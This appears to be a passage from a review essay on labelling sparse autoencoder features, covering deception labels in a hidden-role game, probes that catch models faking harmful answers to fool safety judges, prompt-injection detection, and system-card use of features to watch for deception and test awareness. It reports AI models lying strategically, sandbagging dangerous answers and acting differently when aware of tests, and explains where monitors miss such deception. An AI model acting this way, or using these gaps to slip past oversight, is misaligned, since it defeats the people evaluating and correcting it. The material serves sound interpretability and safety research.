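All these SAEs used the same model, layer, training text and dictionary size. The judge read passages, not labels, so the explainer can't have caused the difference. Sampling error is only two or three percentage points on each figure, so a doubling is well beyond chance. This is the best available evidence that the choice of unit affects how many features need an abstract label. It also suggests that the language model contains more high-level information than an ordinary SAE's features reveal. But some of the lexical detail must come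 from the model itself, because the clusters Gordon and colleagues found without an SAE also separate different uses of single tokens.

The census is much weaker evidence about how many ordinary features are lexical. The 83% of BatchTopK features that failed include both features with a surface rule and features with no pattern, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind. If incoherent features were as common as in the dictionary that Kim and colleagues studied (43% to 46%), only 37% to 40% of all the BatchTopK features would have a surface rule. That dictionary came from another model, so these figures only illustrate how uncertain the number is.

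One language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, made all the judgements, and Wang and colleagues report no human check. Because the judging was blind, the model's errors are more likely to distort the absolute percentages than the ranking, though it might still make different errors on different SAEs. The printed instructions don't mention any marks on the active tokens. If there were none, a feature that fires on one ordinary word in a long passage could easily look incoherent, or seem to track a topic that the passages happen to share. Comparing the model's judgements with people's on a hundred features from each SAE would test for these errors and take little effort.

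The rubric also counts a topic as a concept. A chunk's average captures its topic well, so many of the additional features may be about topics like medicine or football. Someone looking for intentions or plans would want to know how many of the features represent them.

### Reasoning without its usual words

In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues studied reasoning directly. A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five relations: planning, backtracking, causal explanation, reasoning from an assumption, and generalising from examples. For each relation, they used 400 passages to choose one feature per SAE and 100 to test it. They set each feature's detection cutoff so that the feature fired on at most 5% of a sample of ordinary documents. They then tested it on the original passages, on new passages that kept the relation but avoided its usual words, and on passages that kept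 the words but dropped the relation.

The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of passages that backtrack without the usual words, while the features from the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This counts against the strictest assumption in Ma and colleagues' theory. Differently worded backtracking seems to share something stable that an SAE can find, at least in averaged activations.

Wang and colleagues also average the detection rate when the cue words are removed and the rejection rate when only those words remain. A feature that never fires would score 50% on this measure, and one that only detects the cue words would score 0%. Across the five relations, BatchTopK scored 46.6%, Temporal 25.9% and the three Joint-Chunk settings 59.2% to 64.0%. Temporal had the best detection rate on the original passages but the lowest score on this measure, so its chosen features appear to rely heavily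 on cue words. The Joint-Chunk scores are higher, but not far above the 50% that a feature that never fires would get.

The test is harder for the token-level SAEs by design. Wang and colleagues wrote one set of passages without the words on which the BatchTopK and Temporal features had fired, and another set with them. They didn't do the same for the chunk-level features, which may depend on different words that stayed in the passages. They acknowledge this, and argue that people searching for reasoning need features that work without obvious words. A fairer comparison would remove each feature's own strongest words and measure how much of the 66% remains.

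How lexical a feature appears also depends partly on how researchers combine its token activations. Wang and colleagues averaged the BatchTopK features over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoffs, without changing the features themselves. Detection of the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, while rejection of passages with only the cue words rose by 24 points.

### Features that stay steady

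Temporal SAEs still encode one token at a time but use the order of the text. Bhalla and colleagues start from the idea that topic and intent change slowly, while grammar and word choice change from token to token. They reserve a fifth of the dictionary for high-level features, which must rebuild as much of the activation as they can before the rest fill in the details. An extra training term rewards the high-level features for staying similar between neighbouring tokens. In one direction, it is

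L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)) ]

where zᵢ holds the high-level strengths at a token in text i, zᵢ′ holds those at the token before it, N is the number of texts in the batch, and s is cosine similarity. The term is small when a token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from other texts. Without that comparison, features could satisfy the requirement by never changing at all.

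Bhalla and colleagues tested the features by training simple classifiers on exam questions to predict the subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary ones on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. When they replaced the comparison with a plain penalty on change, accuracy fell by 7 points for subject and 10 for question. The new term therefore helps features carry information about the wider text.

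Detection scores did not reflect the improvement. On Gemma 2 2B, all three types of SAE averaged 0.83. On Pythia-160M, the temporal SAE scored 0.81 and BatchTopK 0.85. These averages alone would give a researcher no reason to prefer the SAE with more information about subjects.

Wang and colleagues' census found no more high-level features in their temporal SAE than in BatchTopK, but the two findings are compatible. A classifier needs only a few good features for each subject, whereas a census samples the whole dictionary, and training does not encourage four fifths of a temporal dictionary to stay steady. Wang and colleagues also used a larger model and allowed 128 active features per token, against 20 in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments. Running the census separately on the high-level fifth would show whether sampling the whole dictionary explains the difference.

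The training also may not reliably produce smooth features. Bhalla and colleagues measured how abruptly features change, so lower numbers mean smoother features. On Pythia, they reported 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the rest. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own temporal SAE on the same layer and found the reverse, with 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the rest. On Gemma, both teams found the high-level group smoother.

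Steadiness may be the wrong criterion for some concepts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reports that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions. Its SAEs therefore train on the average over a whole span and don't require features to stay steady across neighbouring tokens. A method that rewards steadiness could find many more topics, which can last for pages, while still missing retractions, which may take only three words.

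### Features that carry information forward

Luo and colleagues let the SAE learn how long each feature should last. They first found that after an ordinary feature fires, later activation vectors still point partly in its direction. This trace faded faster when they replaced the following sentences with sentences from other documents, so it depends on the continuing text. A feature that appears to fire on a single word may therefore mark information that the model keeps for longer, which a list of activating tokens would not show.

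Their SAE gives each feature a running state

hⱼ(t) = mⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − mⱼ) aⱼ(t)

where aⱼ(t) is the feature's new activation at token t and mⱼ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The decoder rebuilds the model's activations from these states. With mⱼ = 0.5, half of the state is gone after one token. With mⱼ = 0.99, that takes about 69 tokens. Nothing in the training determines in advance which features should last.

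Most features turned out to be fast. Luo and colleagues compared the fastest half with the slowest 1%, which is about 160 features, on an automated interpretability score:

| Model | Fast features | Slow features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The slow features carry more information about subject. In text that switches between exam subjects, a classifier using only the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one using features chosen with the correct answers. The fastest features did much worse. So the features that carry the most information about subject get the lower scores, partly because the test uses each feature's new activations and ignores the state the feature has built up.

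Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to showing a surface pattern of activity in features with abstract content. Faster features fire more than expected on nouns, while slower ones favour punctuation and conjunctions. An explainer that looked only at the active tokens could label a slow feature "commas and conjunctions", which would correctly describe where it fires but miss the subject it tracks. In Luo and colleagues' examples, labels for slow features more often described broad subjects, which suggests that the explainer often avoided this mistake. Labels for fast features were often about letters or parts of words, and may well be accurate.

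They also tested whether features could be used to detect prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. They ran Gemma 2 2B on records of agents at work and used a simple classifier on its features to predict whether an injection had occurred. Immediately after the suspicious text, fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the best results. Over the next 350 tokens, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal. Discarding features with low interpretability scores could therefore remove some of those most useful for detecting an attack later on.

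## Labels for deception and other safety concepts

A prompt injection contains suspicious text, but deception may not. A secret Fascist who says "I am a Liberal" is lying, although a Liberal could truthfully say the same words. The difference is what the speaker knows and intends. Similarly, agreeing with a user is sycophantic only if the model would otherwise have answered differently. A model can also behave differently during a test without mentioning the test.

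Concepts such as deception cause problems at each stage of labelling. An explainer given only the 32 tokens around the word "Liberal" can't use the role assigned to the speaker a thousand words earlier. A scorer given the label "the speaker is lying" would have to guess, much as it would with "revising a plan after an obstacle". General web text contains many news reports, novels and court cases about lying, so a feature that fires on words such as "lied" and "deceived" could get the label "deception" and score well but be useless for detecting lies.

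### Lies in a game of hidden roles

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested deception labels in a game where the model's answer is clearly true or false. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden loyalties. The prompt assigns the model the role of Fascist Leader, who wins by becoming president, and provides an invented transcript of five rounds and most of a sixth. Other players then demand to know whether the model is Liberal or Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but also state that nobody can detect a lie and that the incoming president can pardon it.

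All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the rates are rough. The prompt opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. This limitation matters less for testing labels, which only requires lies that researchers can identify with certainty.

They then examined features from Gemma Scope, Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They chose the features by searching the published labels for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood".

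| Feature | Label | Activity during the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

The first four were also inactive on some examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stockbroker and hid insider trading from its managers.

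DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that automatic labels fail to capture strategic dishonesty. Their result is hard to check because they don't report activation values or the threshold for calling a feature inactive. The inactivity of the four features is also stronger evidence against some of their labels than others. A candidate who lies about party loyalty is telling a falsehood in a political speech, so feature 1741 should have fired if its label was accurate. But the game contains no news, so we would expect feature 10248 to be inactive given its label.

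### Why the features stayed inactive

The features may track talk about deception instead of deception itself. The game is good for testing this because its rules include the sentence "Deception in official speeches is a violation of the Constitution." In another version, the teams are called Truthers and Liars. Qwen2.5-72B, playing the leader of the Truthers, falsely claimed to be a Liar, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet truthfully said it was one.

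| Text | Mentions lying | Is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| The rule against deception | Yes | No |
| "I am a Liberal", from the Fascist Leader | No | Yes |
| "I am a Liberal", from a Liberal | No | No |
| "I am a Liar", from the leader of the Truthers | Yes | Yes |
| "I am aligned with the Liars", from a Liar | Yes | No |

A feature for the topic would fire wherever the middle column is "yes", and a feature for the act would fire wherever the last column is "yes". DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report activations for each token, so we can't tell which pattern their features follow. If the four features were inactive even on the rule against deception, they would not respond to the topic in general either.

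The labels may also be too broad. For example, a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" might fire only on adultery in fiction. Reading its activating passages, including the weaker ones, would reveal that.

A third possibility is that no single feature represents the concept. Kim and colleagues describe "incoherent splitting", where two features divide a concept arbitrarily, such as into two subsets of mathematical terms with no discernible distinction. If an SAE divided lies in this way, each feature would miss most of them, but a classifier that used many features could still separate lies from honest answers.

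Finally, the game's text may differ too much from the text used to write the labels. The game is a long prompt for a chat model, whereas explainers usually work from short passages of general text. DeLeeuw and colleagues used SAEs for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma in some of their tests, which removes part of the mismatch. The model may also represent a bluff in a party game differently from a lie to a friend. If so, the game could be a poor test of a correct label.

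The study gives good reason not to use a keyword search for "deception" as a lie detector. But the study can't distinguish between these explanations, mainly because it has no condition in which the model tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues could have run the same transcript with the model as a Liberal, which would have made "I am a Liberal" true. The secrecy feature needs the same comparison, because the game is about secret roles and the feature would probably fire just as reliably when the model told the truth.

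### Steering the features

Researchers can test a feature's label by steering, just as they can test a cluster's name. DeLeeuw and colleagues used an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to steer more than 100 hand-picked features of Llama 3.3 70B on a scale from −1 (full suppression) to +1. They tested the model in a version of the game with snails and slugs. With almost every setting, it kept falsely claiming to be a snail or produced broken text.

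Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked. But avoiding bananas is easier than not lying, because the model only has to choose another topic and doesn't have to give up its best chance of winning. A fairer control would steer a feature that should change some other decision in the game.

Their appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the model's coherence.
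- Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies.
- Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

The second exception is especially relevant to surface labels, because nobody searching for honesty features would choose one labelled as articles and linking words. The label may still be accurate, since public apologies are often formal declarations, and a model pushed towards the wording of an apology may go on to write the rest of it.

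Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found a much clearer effect in the same model, also with Goodfire features. To test whether models that claim to be conscious are playing a role, they steered features labelled for deception and roleplay, setting two to four at a time to values from −0.6 to −0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.6.

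To see whether the features affect honesty more generally, they tried the same kind of steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 question categories they could compare.

This is good evidence that the features influence something related to truthfulness, but it doesn't establish that their labels are right. The figures compare suppression with amplification, so they don't show whether suppression improved the model's normal answers or amplification worsened them. A model playing a character might also repeat a misconception without representing that it is deceiving anyone. Berg and colleagues found that steering had little systematic effect on responses to prompts for violent, sexual or other content that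 models learn to refuse, so it did not simply loosen the model's restrictions. Steering the same number of random features would show how much of the difference depends on the chosen ones.

Their main experiment is harder to interpret. When prompted to attend to its own processing, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may track honesty in general, but the model's claims about consciousness can't be used as evidence for this because nobody knows which answer is honest. TruthfulQA is the better test because its questions have known answers.

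One label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", appears in both steering studies. The results may differ because DeLeeuw and colleagues pushed features to −1 and +1, while Berg and colleagues stayed within the range where they say Goodfire's features are most stable. A small effect is also easier to detect in one task than in the other. If steering reduced the chance of a lie in the game from 95% to 80%, all five trials would still contain lies about a third of the time. A shift of that size would be easy to see in an average over 817 questions.

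### Probes trained on dishonest answers

Researchers can look for deception without using labelled features at all. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on a model's activations, using examples they have already sorted. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, trained probes on pairs in which a model presents the same true fact honestly or dishonestly, as instructed. The probe's score for a new answer is

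score = (1/T) Σₜ (w · hₜ + b)

where hₜ is the activation vector at token t, T is the number of tokens, and w and b are the values the probe has learned. The tokens include any written reasoning as well as the answer.

They were interested in models that respond to dangerous requests with instructions that look harmful but don't work. These answers fooled every output-based judge they tried. To get cases that they could verify, they used EvilMath, a set of maths problems reworded around harmful topics, and told the models to protect safety by answering dishonestly. If a model got a problem wrong after solving its harmless version, they counted the answer as dishonest. The probes' F1 rose with model size:

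| Model | Probe F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.73 |
| Nemotron 7B | 0.27 |
| Nemotron 14B | 0.32 |
| Nemotron 32B | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.96 |

These figures come from the best layer of each model, so they may slightly overstate the probes' performance. On the three 32-billion-parameter models, the probes also flagged over 99% of faked answers to dangerous requests and under 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

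A further experiment with Qwen3 32B makes it unlikely that the probe got those last results by detecting harmful subjects. Panfilov and colleagues used an automated attack to get the model to answer dangerous requests. When a prompt told the model to fake its answers, the probe classified 96% of the harmful-looking ones as dishonest. Without that prompt, the probe classified the truly harmful answers as honest.

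The probe might instead be detecting the model's stated plan to deceive. On EvilMath, GPT-5 did about as well as the probes on average when it read the reasoning and answers, so much of the evidence is visible in the text. The experiment with Qwen3 32B had written reasoning turned off, but there the probe could have detected the instruction to fake. To remove the instruction, Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ to give wrong answers to harmful maths problems, and the probe still separated its honest and dishonest answers. However, they also report that probes fail on models whose written reasoning is unfaithful. No single control rules out every simpler cue, but together they make a good case that the probes detect more than a topic.

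Panfilov and colleagues also steered QwQ along the probe's direction. Steering one way reduced the share of dishonest answers on EvilMath to 5%, and steering the opposite way raised it to 96%. The direction therefore affects whether the model answers dishonestly, as well as indicating when it does.

These results show that some models carry a usable signal of dishonesty, but nobody ran a probe on the game transcripts, so we don't know whether Gemma carried one there. A probe has advantages over a single feature because it learns from examples of dishonesty and can draw on the whole activation vector. If a probe detected the lies in the game while every feature labelled for deception stayed inactive, that would be strong evidence that the SAE or its labels had missed the concept.

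DeLeeuw and colleagues similarly used SAE features without their labels. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found the trade but didn't make it, or refused. In two-dimensional plots of the SAE activations, the trades and refusals formed separate groups. DeLeeuw and colleagues take this as a sign that unlabelled activations contain information that the deception labels miss.

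The responses were grouped by whether they made a trade rather than whether they lied. In a smaller Llama model, the features that best separated the groups had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". If the activations came partly from the responses, these features could separate the groups because a response that makes a trade contains an order. The labels would then be accurate, and we would learn little about deception from the result.

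### Coffee, coffins and exposure

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe similar problems with more ordinary concepts. They use two criteria from the philosopher Freiesleben for whether part of a model represents a concept: the part should activate on instances of the concept, and changing it should change the concept's role in the output. They examined SAE features from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found several that were mislabeled.

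| Label | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | The token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| "Morocco" and related concepts | The token "mor", including in "morals" |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" |

Steering supported the more literal reading of the "coffee" feature. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model described a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to respond to and influence the same piece of spelling, so its label, like that of the "forever" feature, is too abstract. A "deception" label could have the same fault, which would be harder to notice because texts that contain the word are usually about deception.

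Labels also described the differences between features poorly. Three features in different layers all had the label "references to coffee", but they fired on different words and had different effects when steered. For five coffee features in a single layer, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to match each label. Each feature should have responded more strongly than the other four to its own list, but by their totals only two did.

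Some features were active on nearly every token. One was labeled "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings" but was active on 94% of tokens. A search for features about oversight would return it, and anyone monitoring its activity would get alarms almost constantly.

Steering was hard to interpret as well. When asked for its favourite sport, the model normally chose baseball. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened a tennis feature slightly, the model chose soccer, and it chose tennis only at twice that strength. A test at only the lower strength could therefore have suggested that a correct label was wrong. This is also a reason to be cautious about the failed steering in the game.

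Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate problems, so the examples don't provide an error rate. They also found abstract labels that worked well, including "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness". They argue that even a few failures are serious for safety work if nothing in the labels distinguishes failures from successes. They therefore want researchers to focus on predicting and controlling a model's output.

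That argument is convincing for an unchecked label, but researchers can test a label before they rely on it. One sentence about a coffin is enough to show that the "coffee" label is wrong. Nobody can write test sentences by hand for a whole dictionary, but a safety team that monitors a few dozen features could write them for each one.

### Labelled features in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which report how they tested a new model before release. The examples here all come from Anthropic, which uses labelled features to look for problems that might not show in the model's behaviour.

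Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes "model diffing", in which Anthropic compared feature activity across versions of the model on the same evaluations. People then inspected the ten features whose activity had increased most. A feature labelled "Narrative storytelling prose" became much more active on scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail or sabotage research. Anthropic says the significance of these changes is unclear, and suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as fiction.

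That interpretation depends on what the label means. If the feature tracks a belief that the events are fictional, its rise could matter a great deal, because the model might behave worse when the events are real. If it tracks a style of writing, the rise may only reflect a change in the style of the model's replies. Comparing the feature's activity on factual text in a literary style with its activity on plainly written fiction would help distinguish these two possibilities.

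Second, Anthropic monitored a hand-picked set of features on transcripts from training and saw no substantial rise in those for deception or awareness of evaluation. The "fraud/deception" feature was active on roleplay, while "holding back true thoughts" was active when the model deceived by omission after a prompt injection. In the game, too, a feature about concealment fired during deception and the feature with the most obvious label responded to something else.

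False alarms are much easier to notice than misses in this kind of monitoring. If a deception feature fires on roleplay, someone who reads the transcript can see the mistake, but nothing prompts anyone to read a transcript in which the model lied and the feature stayed inactive. Seeing no rise in the features' activation is therefore reassuring only if they are known to fire on the kind of deception that matters. Running them on known lies, including lies without telltale words, would test this.

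Another feature in the card, like EleutherAI's pronoun feature, is easier to describe by the words it promotes than by what activates it. It promotes "loyal" and "faithful", but it was active on formatting tokens, tool-use markers and seemingly random parts of images.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes Anthropic's use of diffing and steering on the model, along with probes for evaluation awareness. According to the news site Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were active on a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

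Neither label mentions tests, so a search for "evaluation" would have missed both features. They stood out because their activity had changed. The steering result is better evidence of their role than the labels are, since it shows an effect on the behaviour Anthropic cared about. The label "Rationalism and AI safety" might accurately describe the text that activates its feature but leave out why the feature matters.

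Anthropic used labelled features to search transcripts on a large scale for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to *Section 4b* of an unofficial online summary of the system card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those with 99th-percentile activations for features such as deception and reward hacking. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

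A percentile threshold is useful for choosing what to read, but you can tell little from the number of flags about how often a model deceives. If Anthropic calculated the percentile over transcripts, each feature would flag about 1% of them however often the model lied. The later filtering matters more because it is based on what happened, but it can't recover deceptive transcripts that the features never flagged.

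*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, mentions two other useful choices. Anthropic trained the SAE on a version of the model that had already undergone some post-training, which should reduce the mismatch between the SAE and the behaviour under study. It also used gradients to estimate which features influenced the output. Ronge and colleagues point out that, in Anthropic's earlier research, such estimates matched the effects of removing a feature much better than the feature's activation did. These estimates help identify features that influence the output, but the features' labels still need separate tests.

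Labels also reach people who can't check them. TechRadar reported that Anthropic had found signals of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" that did not always appear in Mythos Preview's responses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites such features in discussing whether people could lose control of AI systems. Both labels sound like descriptions of intent, but a feature that responds to stories about manipulation could have the same label. Outside readers would need to see the text that activates a feature to tell whether it tracks intent or the topic of manipulation.

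A model's judgement that a feature concerns safety is an even weaker check. *SAFER* (2025) examines reward models, which score possible responses during training. It selects the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected responses, has GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, and keeps those rated 5, the top score. This tests whether a feature looks relevant but doesn't test whether its label predicts when it fires. A feature for the word "exposure" could get a high rating if GPT-4o saw only passages about chemicals. *SAFER* also uses its features to alter training data and measures the effect, which is a better test of their usefulness.

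### Comparing safety labels with ordinary ones

No published study appears to compare the accuracy of labels for safety concepts and ordinary concepts under one protocol. The banana test in *The Secret Agenda* is somewhat similar, but it compares steering a topic with steering a decision and doesn't measure label accuracy. Ronge and colleagues describe some labels that work and others that don't, but they chose those labels as examples.

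A useful comparison would match the two groups of features by layer, how often they fire and how much context is needed to identify the concept, and would test both with hard negatives. Labels for "deception" will almost certainly look worse than labels for "coffee", because a single word is usually enough to identify coffee. Retractions, broken promises or changes of plan would be better comparisons, because they need about as much context as deception. If labels for deception did about as badly as labels for those, the main problem would be short passages and hidden context. If they did clearly worse, researchers would need an explanation specific to deception, such as the large amount of text that talks about lying without containing a lie.

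## Methods meant to correct the bias

Researchers have tried to improve labels by making the tests harder, measuring what a feature does to the model's output, reading labels from the model's weights, scoring features without labelling them, and giving explainers tools for running experiments. None of these methods changes the features themselves, so if a feature fires on a single word, the best any of them can do is name that word.

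### Harder negatives

A broad label such as "the word 'stop'" scores well against random text because the word rarely appears there. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. A label that also fits these sentences is too broad. Including them in scoring makes it harder for a bad label to pass, and an explainer given them can add the missing condition to the label.

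How much they help depends on the kind of resemblance. Suppose again that a feature fires on "stop" only after a negation. These two sentences don't activate it:

| Sentence | What it shares with the activating text | Label it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| "Meet me at the bus stop." | The word | The word "stop" |
| "She kept running through the rain." | The theme | Determination to carry on |

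A text search would find the first sentence, while an embedding model that compares meanings would be more likely to find the second. A fair test needs both kinds, because a test with only the first would lower the scores of surface labels and barely affect abstract ones, replacing one bias with another.

Paulo and colleagues suggest instead drawing hard negatives from text that activates a feature with a similar decoder direction but doesn't activate the feature being tested. The negatives are then chosen using the SAE's own directions rather than someone's idea of similar text. However, this method can only test distinctions that the dictionary contains. If no nearby feature fires on "bus stop", the test won't include that phrase.

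Hard negatives reveal labels that are too broad, but not ones that are too narrow. To show that the label "the word 'wait'" is too narrow for a feature that tracks changes of plan, a researcher needs text that activates the feature without containing the word. Ma, Liang and colleagues used Gemini to search for counterexamples that would reveal both kinds of error.

Another way to check a label is to write text that fits it and see whether that text activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions, but text written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. Text written from the paper's own label, which names the programming language Dart and two terms used with it, activated the feature strongly. Neuronpedia's label had the topic roughly right but was far too broad.

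Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also divide labels into components, because existing labels tend not to account for features with more than one meaning. This could help with both surface and abstract errors. If a feature fires on "buffer" and "Buffy", a single short phrase will probably be incomplete or vague, but separate components could record both a meaning and a spelling pattern. The components would still need testing, since an explainer can add a theme that the feature doesn't track.

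### Scoring the effect on output

Paulo and colleagues' intervention score is designed to measure how well a label describes what a feature makes the model write, which detection and fuzzing can't do. It addresses a gap in both the evidence given to the explainer and the test the scorer applies.

For each feature, they take 30 prompts and end each one at the first token that activates the feature. The model then writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer reads each continuation and calculates the probability of the label as a description of it. The score is

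S = Eₓ [ Eᵢ log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

where x is a prompt, z is the label, i is a continuation with the feature strengthened, and g is a normal one. E means an average, and p is the probability that the scorer assigns to the label. If the label "reputation" had a probability of 0.001 after normal text and 0.02 after text with the feature strengthened, it would score log 20, or about 3.0.

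Pushing any feature hard enough makes the output predictable and therefore easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues avoid rewarding this by comparing features at the same strength, which they define as

σ = Eₓ [ D_KL(p ‖ p_I) ]

Here p and p_I are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the intervention, and D_KL measures how far apart they are.

The labels also come from different evidence. The explainer sees ten prompts and the tokens whose probabilities rose most in each. In one worked example, these tokens include "4", "10" and "one", and the label is "numbers".

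In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, these labels scored higher than labels shuffled among the features, and features from a trained SAE scored higher than random ones. Intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores. The "reputation" feature shows why. It fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next, which is a complicated pattern in the input but a simple one in the output.

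But the correlation is weak, and each score applies to a different label for the feature, so a high intervention score doesn't show that the label written from the activating text was wrong. Features in early layers had consistently low intervention scores, so the method is of little use for them.

Intervention scoring may also be biased toward labels that name individual words. The explainer works from lists of tokens, and the scorer reads at most eight new tokens. If the text contains "reputation", a language model will assign the label "reputation" a higher probability because the word has just appeared. A feature that made a model mislead someone over several paragraphs would be much harder to detect this way.

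*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) adds output evidence to the usual labelling pipeline. According to Liu and Deng (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026), the method multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which converts activations into a score for every possible next token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the feature promotes most directly. They can show, for example, that a feature active on commas promotes "her" and "she".

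Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues score labels by how well they predict the effects of steering. This tests a feature's role better than checking where the feature fires. But the new evidence is still a list of words, and it leaves out what later layers do with the feature's contribution. It should help most with features that promote a recognisable set of words, and least with features that affect the output indirectly.

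### Reading tokens from the weights

The tokens linked to a feature can also come from the model's weights alone, without any activating text. Meng and colleagues used decoder directions to generate labels, but they needed a fine-tuned language model to do it. Liu and Deng use only matrix multiplication:

input scores = eᵢ W_Eᵀ

output scores = norm(dᵢ) W_U

The encoder direction eᵢ determines when feature i fires, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what the feature adds to the model's activations. W_E contains the token embeddings, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step. The input scores estimate which tokens switch the feature on, and the output scores estimate which tokens it promotes.

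Describing a feature by input scores for single tokens removes the explainer and its preferences, but it also removes nearly all context. If a feature fires on "stop" only after a negation, the scores might rank "stop" highest, but they could not show that the feature needs the negation.

Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Many of these features would get surface labels under the definition used here. One has the top tokens "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", and another has forms of "your". A third, with "freezer", "ice" and "coldest", looks more like a theme. The spelling requirement makes it harder for a feature to qualify if it represents a concept that people can express in many unrelated words.

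About a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models passed. That share depends on the thresholds, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median for one layer, so it isn't an estimate of how many features are lexical. The pattern across layers is more informative because it changed little when they moved the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly matched input tokens, and features in late layers mostly matched output tokens. Methods that use only promoted tokens would therefore miss most of the token-based features in Llama's early layers.

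Researchers checked the output scores by removing features from the model while it ran. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a "semantic" feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a matched feature did. This confirms that the features promote the predicted tokens, but doesn't show that a list of tokens is a complete description.

Liu and Deng also found features that mainly affect how attention heads move information between tokens. Some change which tokens a given token attends to, and others make later tokens more likely to attend to that token. Such a feature might fire on full stops and promote no recognisable words, so neither its activating text nor its output tokens would reveal its role. Their method measures that role but doesn't produce a searchable label for it.

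### Finding the context that matters

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) handles token-based and context-dependent features separately. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate what one part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature influences another.

WeightLens finds tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, either directly or through features in earlier layers. It then runs each of these tokens separately through the model, with no other text, and keeps only those that activate the feature. The remaining tokens form the label, with different forms of the same word merged.

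This resembles EleutherAI's scrambling check and gives a rough estimate of how many features respond to tokens without context:

| Model | Features with at least one confirmed token |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.4% |

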